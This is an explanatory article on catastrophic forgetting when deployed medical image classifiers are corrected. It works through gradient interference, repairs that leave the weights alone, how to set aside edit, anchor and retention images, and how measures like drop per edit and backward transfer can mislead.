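# Catastrophic forgetting when correcting deployed medical image classifiers, and what it means for clinical safety

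## How an image classifier learns, and why a correction can erase a diagnosis

A diagnostic image classifier is a program that takes in a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a skin lesion, and outputs a score for each diagnosis on a fixed list. All classifiers misread some images. When a maker learns of such errors in a classifier already in clinical use, it can correct the program by changing its internal numbers until it reads those images correctly. Because the same numbers also produce the diagnoses the program was getting right, a correction can improve its reading of one kind of image and worsen its reading of another. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. In a hospital, it means that the software may miss a disease in April that it detected in March, with the same scanner and the same sort of patient.

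### From image to scores

A modern classifier has millions of numbers called weights. An image enters as a grid of brightness values. The program multiplies these values by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through simple non-linear functions. Each later layer repeats these steps on the previous layer's results. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called features, which is a compressed description of the image. The output layer multiplies the features by a final set of weights to get a score for each diagnosis, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

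The network learns its weights from images whose diagnosis developers already know. They run these images through the network and measure its error with a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right diagnosis a low probability and close to zero when that probability is high. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves the weights a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far. Training consists of many thousands of such steps.

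The images used in these steps are called training images. Developers set aside other images as test images and never train on them, because a network can fit its training images almost perfectly and still do badly on new patients. After developers correct a network by training it on an image it misclassified, a right answer on that image shows little more than that the training ran.

Many recent medical classifiers are vision transformers, the design that *X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) aims to correct. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches, so a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds one extra token that belongs to no patch. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information between the tokens, and a small network then transforms each token separately. By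 the last layer, the extra token holds a summary of the whole image, which the output layer uses to compute the diagnosis. Most laboratory work on forgetting uses older convolutional networks, such as the ResNet family, which slide small filters across the image instead. The argument below applies to both designs because both learn by gradient steps on shared weights.

### What counts as forgetting

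Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an ability a model had, caused by further training or by changing its weights for another purpose. Babendererde, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly exploring client drift and catastrophic forgetting in dynamic learning*, describe a hypothetical model that finds lung lesions in chest CT scans. After an update for Covid-19, it can no longer identify the lesions of bacterial pneumonia. Forgetting also occurs with real medical data. *Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning* reports that plain retraining on each new blood-cell dataset in turn significantly reduced accuracy on the first.

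Drift can look the same as forgetting to a clinician, but in drift the weights stay the same while patients, scanners or practice change. Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, mention a pathology laboratory that switches to a different tissue stain, and the changing link between chest X-ray findings and a Covid-19 diagnosis as doctors learned more about the disease. Drift often causes the errors that prompt a correction, so a hospital can experience drift and then forgetting soon after. To tell them apart, a maker can run the old and new versions of the classifier on the same stored images. Because the images and labels are fixed, any difference in the results must come from the weights.

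Overfitting differs from forgetting, which is the loss of an ability that an earlier test would have shown. An overfitted model does well on its training images but poorly on new ones of the same kind, and it may never have had the ability in question. *Rethinking deep learning in bioimaging through a data centric lens* warns that fine-tuning (continuing to train an already trained model) on only a small new set of images can cause both problems at once, erasing earlier learning and overfitting the model to the new images.

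Catastrophic forgetting got its name from psychologists who wanted to use neural networks as models of human memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on the sums that involve adding two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of the new ones. Five rounds later they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth round there were none. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one lose the first list only gradually, which is why McCloskey and Cohen called the network's failure catastrophic. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in a range of networks, and none of the several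 design variants he tried fixed the problem.

French identifies the root cause of forgetting as the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise from examples to new cases. Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017) explain in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* that a network needs plasticity to learn anything new, but that large changes to its weights disrupt what it learned before, and that a network stable enough to avoid this disruption cannot learn the new material. This underlying tension is called the stability-plasticity dilemma. A locked model, which never changes in use, is at the stable extreme, so it forgets nothing but also keeps all its errors.

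### The missing term

If a manufacturer fine-tunes a classifier only on its known errors, the loss measures performance on those images alone. It does not rise when the model starts to miss a pneumonia it used to detect, so the gradient steps are not adjusted to prevent this. Whether the model can still make the old diagnosis depends on how the updates for the new cases happen to affect it.

That effect has a simple approximate formula. Write g_new for the gradient of the loss on a new case, g_old for the gradient on an old case, and η for the learning rate. A step on the new case moves the weights by −η g_new. For a small move, the change in any smooth function is its gradient multiplied by the move, entry by entry, and summed. So, to first order:

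change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the product is positive, both cases require moving the weights in roughly the same direction, and fixing the new case also improves the old one. If it is zero, the old case is unaffected. If it is negative, the old loss goes up. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) and *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) both start from this expansion, and the second calls a positive product synergy and a negative one interference. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) ties both effects to weight sharing. Two cases that depend on entirely separate weights can neither help nor harm each other, so a maker who wants a fix to carry over to similar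 patients is relying on the same sharing that puts the other diagnoses at risk.

The formula covers one small step. For a whole training run, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) derives an upper bound on forgetting from the running sum of these inner products, weighted by the learning rate, and from the squared learning rates. Actual forgetting can also exceed the first-order estimate because the loss surface is curved. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) finds that in deep networks, the updates for a new task align, without anyone intending it, with the directions in which the old task's loss rises most steeply.

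### A correction in three steps

A classifier with two features and two weights is enough to show all this. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a positive score means "diseased". The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability of disease. Its gradient on a case is (p − y) times the case's features, where y is 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one. The weights start at (1, 1), and the learning rate is 1.

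The old case, from a diseased patient, has features (1, 0.5) and scores 1.5, so the classifier gets it right. The new case, from a healthy patient, has features (0.5, 1) and also scores 1.5, which is a false alarm. The maker trains only on the new case. On the first step, p is 0.82, the gradient is 0.82 × (0.5, 1) = (0.41, 0.82), and the weights drop to (0.59, 0.18). The maker then takes two more steps in the same way.

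| Steps taken | Weights | New case (healthy) | Old case (diseased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 1.00) | 1.50, wrong | 1.50, right |
| 1 | (0.59, 0.18) | 0.48, wrong | 0.68, right |
| 2 | (0.28, −0.43) | −0.29, right | 0.07, barely right |
| 3 | (0.07, −0.86) | −0.83, right | −0.36, wrong |

After two steps, the classifier classifies the healthy patient correctly, and the diseased patient's score is still barely on the correct side of zero. The third step moves the healthy patient's score further from zero, but it also pushes the diseased patient's score across zero, so the classifier misses the disease. Nothing in the training indicates that it should stop after the second step, because the loss on the new case is still falling.

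The first-order formula correctly predicts that the old loss will rise, but somewhat underestimates by how much. At the start, g_old is (−0.18, −0.09) and its inner product with g_new is −0.15, so the predicted rise is 0.15. The actual rise is 0.21, from 0.20 to 0.41. For the second step, the prediction is already 0.21, because the old case's gradient grows as its score falls. A confidently correct diagnosis starts with a small gradient, so the formula initially predicts only a small rise in its loss and is a poor guide to the loss many steps later.

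The same classifier could have classified both patients correctly. Weights of (1, −1) would give the old case a score of 0.5 and the new one −0.5, both correct. If every step had included the old case's gradient alongside the new one's, three steps would have brought the scores to 0.52 and −0.19, which are also correct. The correction erased the old diagnosis because the loss had no term for the old case. Most methods for limiting forgetting either restore some form of that term or restrict the directions in which the weights can move.

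### Why error cases do extra damage

The misclassified images that a correction targets, called the edit set, are unusually poor training data because they are hard to classify, few in number, and usually from one or two diagnoses.

Hard cases produce larger steps: in the example, the misclassified patient's gradient carried a factor of 0.82 and the correctly classified patient's a factor of 0.18, although both had the same score. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) tested whether the size of the first step matters, using simple striped patterns and handwritten digits. The largest entry in the new task's first gradient correlated strongly with how much of the old task the network later forgot, but the largest entry in the old task's gradient did not.

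A misclassified image also tends to resemble images of the class it was mistaken for. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) analyses a network whose features stay fixed while its final weights continue to train. Training on a new case then changes an old case's score by minus the learning rate, times the overlap between the two cases' features, times the slope of the new case's loss. (The two patients above have an overlap of 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and a slope of 0.82, so the score falls from 1.50 to 0.68.) With no overlap there is no forgetting, and when Ramasesh and colleagues artificially rotated the features of a second task away from those of the first, forgetting shrank as the formula predicts. There is also no forgetting if the new data are identical to the old, labels included, because training only reinforces what the network has already learned. Forgetting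 is worst between these extremes, where features overlap but the required answers differ. A benign mole that a classifier takes for a melanoma is probably close to that worst case, because its features resemble those of real melanomas, which is why the error occurred, but it has the opposite label.

Edit sets can also be small, with between 3 and 93 images in the six tests that Liu and colleagues ran across medical datasets. A great many settings of a network's weights will classify three images correctly, but most of them won't be especially accurate for the thousands of other patients whose images the model will classify. Training on the three images alone does not favor the settings that also work for those patients.

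An edit set concentrated in a few classes adds a further problem. If every image in the set is a missed melanoma, the model can lower the loss by raising the melanoma score for all images, regardless of their content. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities makes them add up to one, so raising the probability of melanoma lowers the combined probability of the other diagnoses. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, describe what happens after long training when some classes are missing from the loss altogether. The features of the missing classes shrink toward a single uninformative point, and their output weights converge to constants that no longer distinguish the classes. A short correction does not usually go that far, but it moves the model in the same direction. Kumari and colleagues note that medical datasets are already prone to this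 problem because some conditions are far more common than others.

### Destroyed, or out of reach

When a model has lost a diagnosis, the features that supported it may be gone, or they may survive in the inner layers while the output layer no longer turns them into the right score. Davari and colleagues (2022) give an extreme example of the second case in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. Shuffling the order of the features just before the output layer makes accuracy collapse completely, although no information is lost.

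The standard check is a linear probe. Researchers freeze the network after it has forgotten a task, then replace its output layer with a new one trained on images from that task. If accuracy comes back, the features were still usable. Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet on a large collection of everyday photographs, then on indoor scenes, birds and flowers in turn. Accuracy on the original photographs fell heavily, but probe accuracy fell much less.

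Ramasesh and colleagues had found something similar two years earlier, using a probe, a new readout that could draw on all the internal layers. Their ResNet's accuracy on its first task fell from 0.77 to 0.59 after training on a second, but was 0.76 with the probe. For a DenseNet, another convolutional design, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.48 and was 0.80 with the probe. The same kind of probe reached only about 0.42 and 0.45 on an untrained network, so the probe alone could not explain the recovered accuracy. The damage was greater near the output, since restoring the earlier weights of the layers there recovered much of the lost accuracy, while restoring those of the layers nearest the image helped far less.

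Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, take this reading furthest. They trained a ResNet on ten groups of ten classes, one group after another, with no protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first group fell from 0.548 to zero, but training a new output layer on the frozen network brought it back to 0.415. Probes on the first three of the network's four blocks of layers did as well as before or slightly better, while performance on the fourth fell to 76% of its earlier level. Trivedi and Melwani conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure to access information the network still holds.

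Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, had already raised a serious objection to this conclusion. A probe can score well on a task the network has never trained on, because features learned from other images are useful too. Forgetting should therefore be measured by how much of the gain from a task later disappears. Suppose a probe scores 60% before the network trains on a task, 70% straight after and 61% some time later. The score has dropped only nine points, but nine of the ten points gained have gone. By this measure, over a sequence of 19 small photograph tasks, the features lost nearly everything they had gained from a task, about as badly as the outputs did. The first few tasks seemed to be exceptions, so Hess and colleagues trained twin networks on the same sequence with one task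 left out. By the end, the probe did almost as well on the omitted task as it did in the network that had trained on it. The other tasks could therefore supply the knowledge that seemed to have survived. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated the probe experiment on another image collection and found the same quick return to the level before training.

This makes the improved early layers in Trivedi and Melwani's network look less like preserved memory and more like general-purpose vision that kept improving with training. Their experiment has no twin network to rule that out. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) offer more detailed evidence that is harder to explain away. They broke a network's features down into recurring visual patterns and tracked each one through later training. Many seemed to vanish, but a single linear map from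 the new features to the old ones recovered a large share of them. That share tended to shrink as more tasks followed.

A deployed medical classifier probably keeps most of its learned features, at least after one modest correction. Such models usually start from weights trained on a large general image collection, and Lanzillotta and colleagues, who tested both ResNets and vision transformers, found that networks pretrained this way lost very little at the feature level. A correction on a few dozen images also disturbs the network much less than training on a new task. But all of these probe experiments used everyday photographs, where classes differ in gross shape and colour. When a diagnosis rests on one faint texture that no other diagnosis in the training data needs, the feature that detects it is the kind of task-specific knowledge that Hess and colleagues saw disappear.

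Patients do not benefit from features that the output layer does not use, but if those features are intact, retraining the output layer may be enough to restore the diagnosis. Both the probe and this retraining require labelled images from the old task, so a manufacturer that kept none can do neither. Restoring the layers nearest the output to their earlier weights requires only a saved copy of the old version, but it would probably undo much of the correction as well.

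## Deciding what to change, and which images to set aside first

Leaving the weights alone avoids forgetting, so a maker with a list of errors should first check whether the weights are at fault. Often they aren't, and the reference label may be wrong, the threshold for flagging a patient may be too high or too low, or a clinic may have bought a new scanner. Other errors come from a rare variant of a known disease, a disease the model has no output for, or reliance on an irrelevant feature of the image.

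### Finding the cause

Labels are worth checking first, because a correction trained on a wrong label teaches the model a wrong diagnosis. What counts as an error also depends on how long the maker follows patients to confirm the diagnosis. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system on images from 115,973 women in the UK's National Health Service. Its sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom it flagged, was 0.541 when they counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, and 0.913 when they counted only cancers found at that screening. The system flagged a quarter of the cancers that surfaced between screenings, which would have been counted as false alarms with a shorter follow-up. Kumari and colleagues note that some experts favour a particular diagnosis when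 labelling images, so errors that cluster around one reader or one laboratory suggest bad labels.

A misplaced threshold changes how many patients the model flags but not how it ranks them. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. When Kelly and colleagues ran the same system in the background at 12 London sites, its AUC was 0.98, as before. But it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. They had set the threshold on images from about 2016 and were using it in 2023.

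Errors from a new scanner or site share a device, software version or start date, which the image file usually records. Settings can differ even between machines of the same model. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences across the UK, using test images that screening units already take for quality control.

A change in how common the disease is can look much like a new scanner, because both shift the model's scores. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to separate the two without labels. The method compares new images with a reference collection twice, first using the classifier's scores and then using features from a second network trained on images without diagnoses. If either comparison shows a difference,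 the method estimates the new disease rate, resamples the reference images to match it, and compares the features again. If the difference disappears, the disease rate has changed, but if it persists, the images themselves have changed. A further check on the scores shows whether both happened. With 500 new images, the method identified the right cause more than 80% of the time for most single changes. It cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, and it needs all the images from the new source, including the ones the model got right.

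The other causes have little to do with device or date. Errors from a rare variant occur on every scanner, and the misclassified images look alike to a specialist. The model has no label for a new disease, so if its probabilities must add up to one, it divides them among the diagnoses it has, sometimes giving one of them high confidence. To test for an irrelevant feature, such as a surgeon's ink mark beside a mole, the maker can edit it out of the image and see whether the score changes.

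A plausible explanation for a drop in performance may not be the right one. In *The silent trial*, a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in young children did much worse when its developers ran it on new patients without showing clinicians the results. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different even after identical preprocessing. The developers gave the model each child's age and kidney side as extra inputs. The AUC rose slightly and the other measures did not change, so age and kidney side probably explained little of the drop.

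### Repairs that leave the weights alone

Moving the threshold is the easiest repair. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied a commercial system to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. With a single threshold of 23 out of 100, it flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images but only 5.0% of the Philips ones, and missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips machines. Separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 16 for Philips and 30 for GE cut the overall flagged share from 18.6% to 12.7% and caught two more of the cancers that radiologists had found. Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, so the true gain may be smaller. Separate thresholds also make a score of 20 mean something different on each machine, so a radiologist who moves between them may dismiss a cancer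 because its score looks low.

Manufacturers often have to reset a threshold before they know which patients were ill. Kelly and colleagues therefore used the recall rate to set theirs, aiming to stay within two percentage points of the first human reader's rate. The new thresholds lowered the recall rate to 6.7% and 10.0%, but the second was still more than five points above the human reader's. Recall rate is also a weak guide to safety, because a model can match the reader's rate while recalling the wrong women.

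A maker can also shift the scores instead of moving the threshold. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) replace each score from a new scanner with the score that holds the same rank on the old one. If 0.62 is higher than 90% of scores on the new scanner and 0.41 is higher than 90% on the old one, 0.62 becomes 0.41. On one unfamiliar make of mammography machine, this raised Youden's index from 0.295 to 0.651. The index is sensitivity plus specificity (the share of healthy patients left unflagged) minus one. About 250 unlabelled cases were enough to make the correction.

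The method assumes the disease is equally common among patients imaged on both scanners. If the model flagged 10% of patients at the old clinic, it will flag 10% at the new clinic after alignment. If 20% of patients there have the disease, it will miss at least half of them. The 2023 paper warns against applying alignment automatically when nobody knows why the scores shifted. Alignment also keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot reverse a drop in AUC.

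Later work confirmed the weakness and found a partial way around it. Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, trained small networks to imitate large ones at spotting dividing cells in breast cancer slides, then tested them on a scanner they had never seen. They added one constant to all the small network's scores, chosen to make it agree as closely as possible with the large network on the same unlabelled cells. With five images from the new scanner, this adjustment came close to the result of a threshold set with labels. When they changed the share of dividing cells to 20% or 60%, the adjustment beat keeping the old share of positives by 0.061 to 0.083 in F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cells that really are dividing. Methods that estimate the new rate from the scores failed even when the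 share was left unchanged, and on one scanner where 35% of the cells were dividing, these methods estimated 4% to 9%.

Gao and colleagues also measured how much retraining adds. With their strongest large network as the guide, a small convolutional network scored 0.725 on the new scanner. The constant raised that to 0.762, and recomputing the stored averages that the network uses to rescale its features raised it to 0.777. Retraining on unlabelled images from the new scanner reached 0.788, so more than four fifths of the gain came without changing any learned weights. The result depends on having a large network that performs well on the new scanner. With the weakest of the four large networks as the guide, the constant added only 0.004.

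A maker can also correct the images before they reach the classifier. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) trains a small program to adjust the images, using labelled X-rays and the classifier's errors. Images from the old scanner can skip the program, so their diagnoses stay the same. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) corrects the features instead, using scans of the same slide from different machines. It brought the features of matching tissue 16% to 39% closer, but that does not guarantee a better diagnosis.

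Handing uncertain cases to a clinician works for almost any cause of error, as long as the model is uncertain when it is wrong. It takes staff time, and more of it when the model performs poorly. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) set a confidence gate to let through about half of the images. Only 126 of 614 external images (20.5%) passed. No cancer received a suggestion to skip the biopsy, but only six images received that suggestion.

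Narrowing the stated use goes further by withdrawing the model from a device or patient group. Blum and colleagues consider this for the Philips machine, where the model failed to flag 8 of the 33 cancers even with a threshold set for that machine. Patients imaged on that machine would lose any benefit the model offered, and the software would have to recognise and refuse their images.

Adding a second model to detect the missed disease leaves the first one unchanged, but the second model adds its own false alarms. If each model correctly clears 90% of healthy patients, their mistakes are independent, and either one can raise an alarm, the two together clear only 81%.

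If the maker keeps a separate version for each site or scanner, correcting one version can cause forgetting only where that version runs. But the maker then has to test and monitor every version, and each version has fewer cases to learn from. Having fewer cases matters because *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging* found that training images from other scanners improved accuracy on an individual scanner. Separate versions also fail if the software cannot identify which site or scanner an image came from.

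### When only a weight change will do

If diseased cases from the new source score below many healthy ones, no threshold or rank-preserving alignment can separate them. The maker then has to change the images, the features or the weights, or leave those cases to clinicians. Rare variants and irrelevant features usually cause this problem, because the model gives the wrong kind of image a high score. Kelly and colleagues expect threshold changes to handle moderate drift and substantial changes in imaging to require retraining, though they did not test how much change makes retraining necessary.

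To diagnose a new disease, the model needs a new output as well as new weights. Adapting to a new hospital is different because the list of diagnoses stays the same. Qazi, Hashmi and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Continual Learning in Medical Imaging* and report that adding diagnoses is generally considered the hardest kind of update. A maker who can't yet train for the new disease can add a separate detector or send suspicious cases to a clinician.

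### Four sets of images

Before training starts, the maker should divide the images into four sets, keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. One is the edit set, in which every misclassified image needs a confirmed label. Another is the anchor set, which contains images the model classifies correctly and is used to preserve its existing behaviour during the correction. Liu and colleagues use 500 anchor images by default, drawn from the original training images. On one dataset, they found that a larger anchor set better protected accuracy on other images.

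The retention set contains labelled images of the diagnoses, devices and patients that the model already handled. Developers never train on it, but they test every candidate version on it and keep the best one. After 20 attempts, the best version's score may be partly due to luck with those images, so the maker also needs a final test set that nobody on the project may look at. Someone outside the project opens it once, after the developers have settled on a version. Kelly and colleagues made sure no woman appeared in more than one tuning or test set, and replaced any whose images had already been used to train or test the system. Gao and colleagues wrote down their main comparisons in advance and recorded a digital fingerprint of the file, so that anyone could detect a later change.

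The original training images would suit the anchor set well, but the maker may no longer have them. Kumari and colleagues note that privacy rules can limit access to a short period or forbid it. Contracts can do the same, and some of the mammograms used for the 2023 alignment method came from hospitals in the UK and Hungary under commercial licences. In other cases, a hospital or the maker has deleted the images on schedule.

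Some uses of the images don't require keeping them. Liu and colleagues store a table of sums computed from the network's internal activations on the anchor images, and their method needs only that table during a correction. The maker has to compute the table while the images still exist, and it works only with the version of the model that produced it. A maker can also collect fresh images from the old scanners and train the new version to give the same answers as the old one, including its mistakes. Neither method can replace the retention set, because testing for a lost diagnosis requires real images with known answers. A maker without old images has to collect and label new ones.

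### Forty missed skin cancers

A hypothetical model sorts photographs of skin lesions into melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and several benign diagnoses. Some clinics buy a new dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier for examining skin, and photograph 1,200 lesions with it in two months. Dermatologists report 40 cancers that the model called benign, but pathologists recheck the biopsies and find that four of these lesions were benign. The model therefore missed 30 of the 70 melanomas and 6 of the 30 squamous cell carcinomas.

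All the errors come from the new device, but the clinics that bought it might also see different patients. Photographing another 300 lesions with both the old and the new dermatoscope shows that the device is the cause, because the same lesions get lower cancer scores on the new one. These pairs are also ideal for aligning scores, because the disease rate is the same in both sets of images. Alignment recovers five of the six missed carcinomas but only eight of the 30 missed melanomas. The other 22 score below hundreds of harmless moles, and a threshold low enough to catch them would flag 40% of all benign lesions.

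So the ranking of melanomas has failed, and the maker decides to change the weights. A separate version for the new dermatoscope would protect everyone else, but some clinics upload images through an app that removes the device name. Until the correction is ready, a dermatologist reads every image from the clinics that bought the device. The maker divides the images like this:

| Set | Contents | Use |
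|---|---|---|
| Edit | 30 melanomas and 6 squamous cell carcinomas, all from the new dermatoscope | Training |
| Anchor | 500 correctly classified lesions from older dermatoscopes, covering every diagnosis; 250 benign lesions and 50 cancers from the new one | Training |
| Retention | 200 melanomas, 200 squamous cell carcinomas and 1,000 benign lesions from older dermatoscopes; 300 benign lesions from the new one | Testing each candidate version |
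| Final test | 200 melanomas, 200 squamous cell carcinomas and 1,000 benign lesions from the older dermatoscopes, and the same again from the new one | One test at the end |

The benign lesions from the new dermatoscope are few but important. Every image in the edit set is a cancer photographed with that device, so a model trained on those images alone could learn that the device's colour cast means cancer. The benign anchors penalise this shortcut during training, and the benign images in the retention set show whether the model has learned it anyway. The older images also need to be varied. *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging* reports that a model stayed accurate on every scanner it had seen when its stored training images remained diverse.

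The minimum of 200 per dangerous diagnosis comes from Kelly and colleagues, who estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers in a subgroup. In one of their subgroups, which had only 21 cancers, the system agreed with the human readers on nearly all of them but still failed the test for being no worse than the readers. The right number for skin cancer depends on the model's sensitivity and on how large a loss the maker is willing to overlook.

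The final test needs 200 cases of each cancer from patients the team has not already studied, which is a lot for a few clinics to supply. At 35 melanomas a month, the clinics using the new dermatoscope will need almost six months to collect enough. Squamous cell carcinomas, at 15 a month, will take more than a year unless other clinics with the same device contribute images. The dermatologists have to keep reading images in the meantime.

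## Measuring what a correction gained and what it lost

When a maker runs the old and new versions of a classifier on the same labelled images, each image has four possible outcomes: both versions are right, both are wrong, only the new one is right, or only the old one is right. Most published measures are ratios of the counts of these outcomes. Each measure omits some of this information, so the same correction can look like a success by one measure and a serious failure by another.

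Take a skin classifier that its maker tests on 1,000 images, 950 of them benign lesions and 50 of them melanomas:

| | Both right | Newly wrong | Newly right | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 845 | 10 | 30 | 65 | 950 |
| Melanoma | 29 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 50 |
| All | 874 | 26 | 31 | 69 | 1,000 |

The old version correctly classified 855 benign lesions and 45 melanomas, and the new version correctly classifies 875 and 30. Accuracy has risen from 90.0% to 90.5%, so a manufacturer that reports only accuracy can truthfully call the new version an improvement, even though sensitivity to melanoma has fallen from 90% to 60%.

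### Fix ratio and test accuracy

The simplest measure of gain is the fix ratio:

fix ratio = edit-set images the new version gets right ÷ all images in the edit set

A low fix ratio means the correction has failed at its main purpose, but a high one is only weak evidence of success because it is measured on training images. Holding back some of the known errors from training gives a better test. Suppose a maker has 36 missed cancers, trains on 26 of them and fixes all 26, but the new version still misses six of the other ten. The new version has mostly memorised its training images. Holding errors back does make the edit set smaller.

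The fix ratio also contains no information about loss. A program that called every lesion a melanoma would fix every missed melanoma.

Makers usually measure loss as a drop in accuracy, on test images that neither version trained on:

accuracy drop = old accuracy − new accuracy

In the example the drop is −0.5 percentage points, so overall accuracy rose. Overall accuracy is an average over the diagnoses, weighted by how many test images each one has. Benign images make up 95% of the test set, so their 2.1-point rise in accuracy adds 2.0 points to the average. Melanomas make up the other 5%, so their 30-point fall subtracts 1.5. If half the test images had been melanomas, overall accuracy would have fallen from 90% to 76% between the same two versions. The gain becomes a loss once melanomas make up more than about 6.6% of the images, so a reader can't interpret an accuracy drop without knowing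 the mix of diagnoses in the test set.

### Accuracy lost per error fixed

Liu and colleagues propose a measure that combines gain and loss, which they call drop per edit:

drop per edit = max(0, accuracy drop in percentage points ÷ number of errors fixed)

The measure divides the accuracy points lost by the number of errors fixed, so lower is better. The idea is reasonable, since the fix ratio alone would give a perfect score to a correction that fixed all eight errors but halved the model's accuracy. But the paper's own results show how the measure can mislead. In a liver-scan task with eight errors to fix, one method fixed a single error, lost no accuracy and scored a perfect 0.00. Another fixed all eight, lost 4.25 points and scored 0.53. The calculation leaves out the seven errors that the first method didn't fix.

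The number of errors fixed also distorts comparisons between datasets. Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 4.04 points on skin images and 0.94 points on blood cells. Because it fixed 93 skin errors and only 14 blood-cell errors, the skin correction got the better (lower) score, 0.04 against 0.07. But if future patients resemble the test images, the skin correction adds about 404 errors for every 10,000 images and the blood-cell correction about 94. The accuracy drop is a rate that applies to all future patients, while the number of errors fixed depends on how many the maker collected. Doubling the edit set with near-copies of the same images would roughly halve the score without benefiting patients.

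The melanoma correction scores zero, the best possible score, however many errors it fixed, because the model's accuracy rose and the formula sets any negative drop to zero. The formula also doesn't account for which diagnosis the model got worse at. When several methods fix every error in the same edit set, drop per edit ranks them exactly as the accuracy drop does. When they fix different numbers of errors, it trades fixes against accuracy at a rate that nobody chose on clinical grounds. Reporting the number of errors fixed alongside the change in accuracy avoids this problem.

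### Loss over a series of updates

Most measures of forgetting come from continual learning, a field that studies networks trained on one task after another. A task there might be a group of diagnoses, a hospital or a scanner. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the network on every task after each round of training and record the results in a grid. R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. With T tasks in all, they define backward transfer as:

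backward transfer = average, over tasks i = 1 to T − 1, of R(T, i) − R(i, i)

Backward transfer compares a network's accuracy on each old task at the end of training with its accuracy just after it learned that task. A positive value means later training helped the old tasks, and a large negative value is catastrophic forgetting. For a single correction, backward transfer is the change in accuracy on the old data.

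One of their experiments shows why average accuracy is not enough. They trained a plain network on 20 tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. When they went through each task's images five times instead of once, final average accuracy fell modestly, from 0.53 to 0.43, but backward transfer fell from −0.08 to −0.40, because the network learned each task better and then lost far more of what it had learned.

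Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, object that backward transfer takes no account of what happened in between. Their alternative uses the best earlier score:

forgetting of a task = highest accuracy on it after any earlier update − accuracy on it now

Average forgetting is the mean of the forgetting on each old task. In one example, accuracy on the first task is 0.7 after the network learns it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after three further tasks. Forgetting on that task is 0.3, the drop from its highest accuracy of 0.8, while backward transfer shows a loss of 0.2 because it is measured from the initial 0.7.

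A maker replacing a deployed version might reasonably give a third answer, a loss of 0.1, because the version now in use scores 0.6. That is the loss patients would experience on the day of the update. But a maker who compares each version only with the previous one could lose two points at each of ten updates and never see a loss larger than two. Comparing with the best past version reveals this slow decline, though it somewhat overstates the loss because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck.

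Published values for backward transfer are hard to compare because papers calculate it differently. Kumari and colleagues found that medical imaging papers often use Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula, but that some compute backward transfer after every task instead of once at the end. The formula should therefore be reported with the value.

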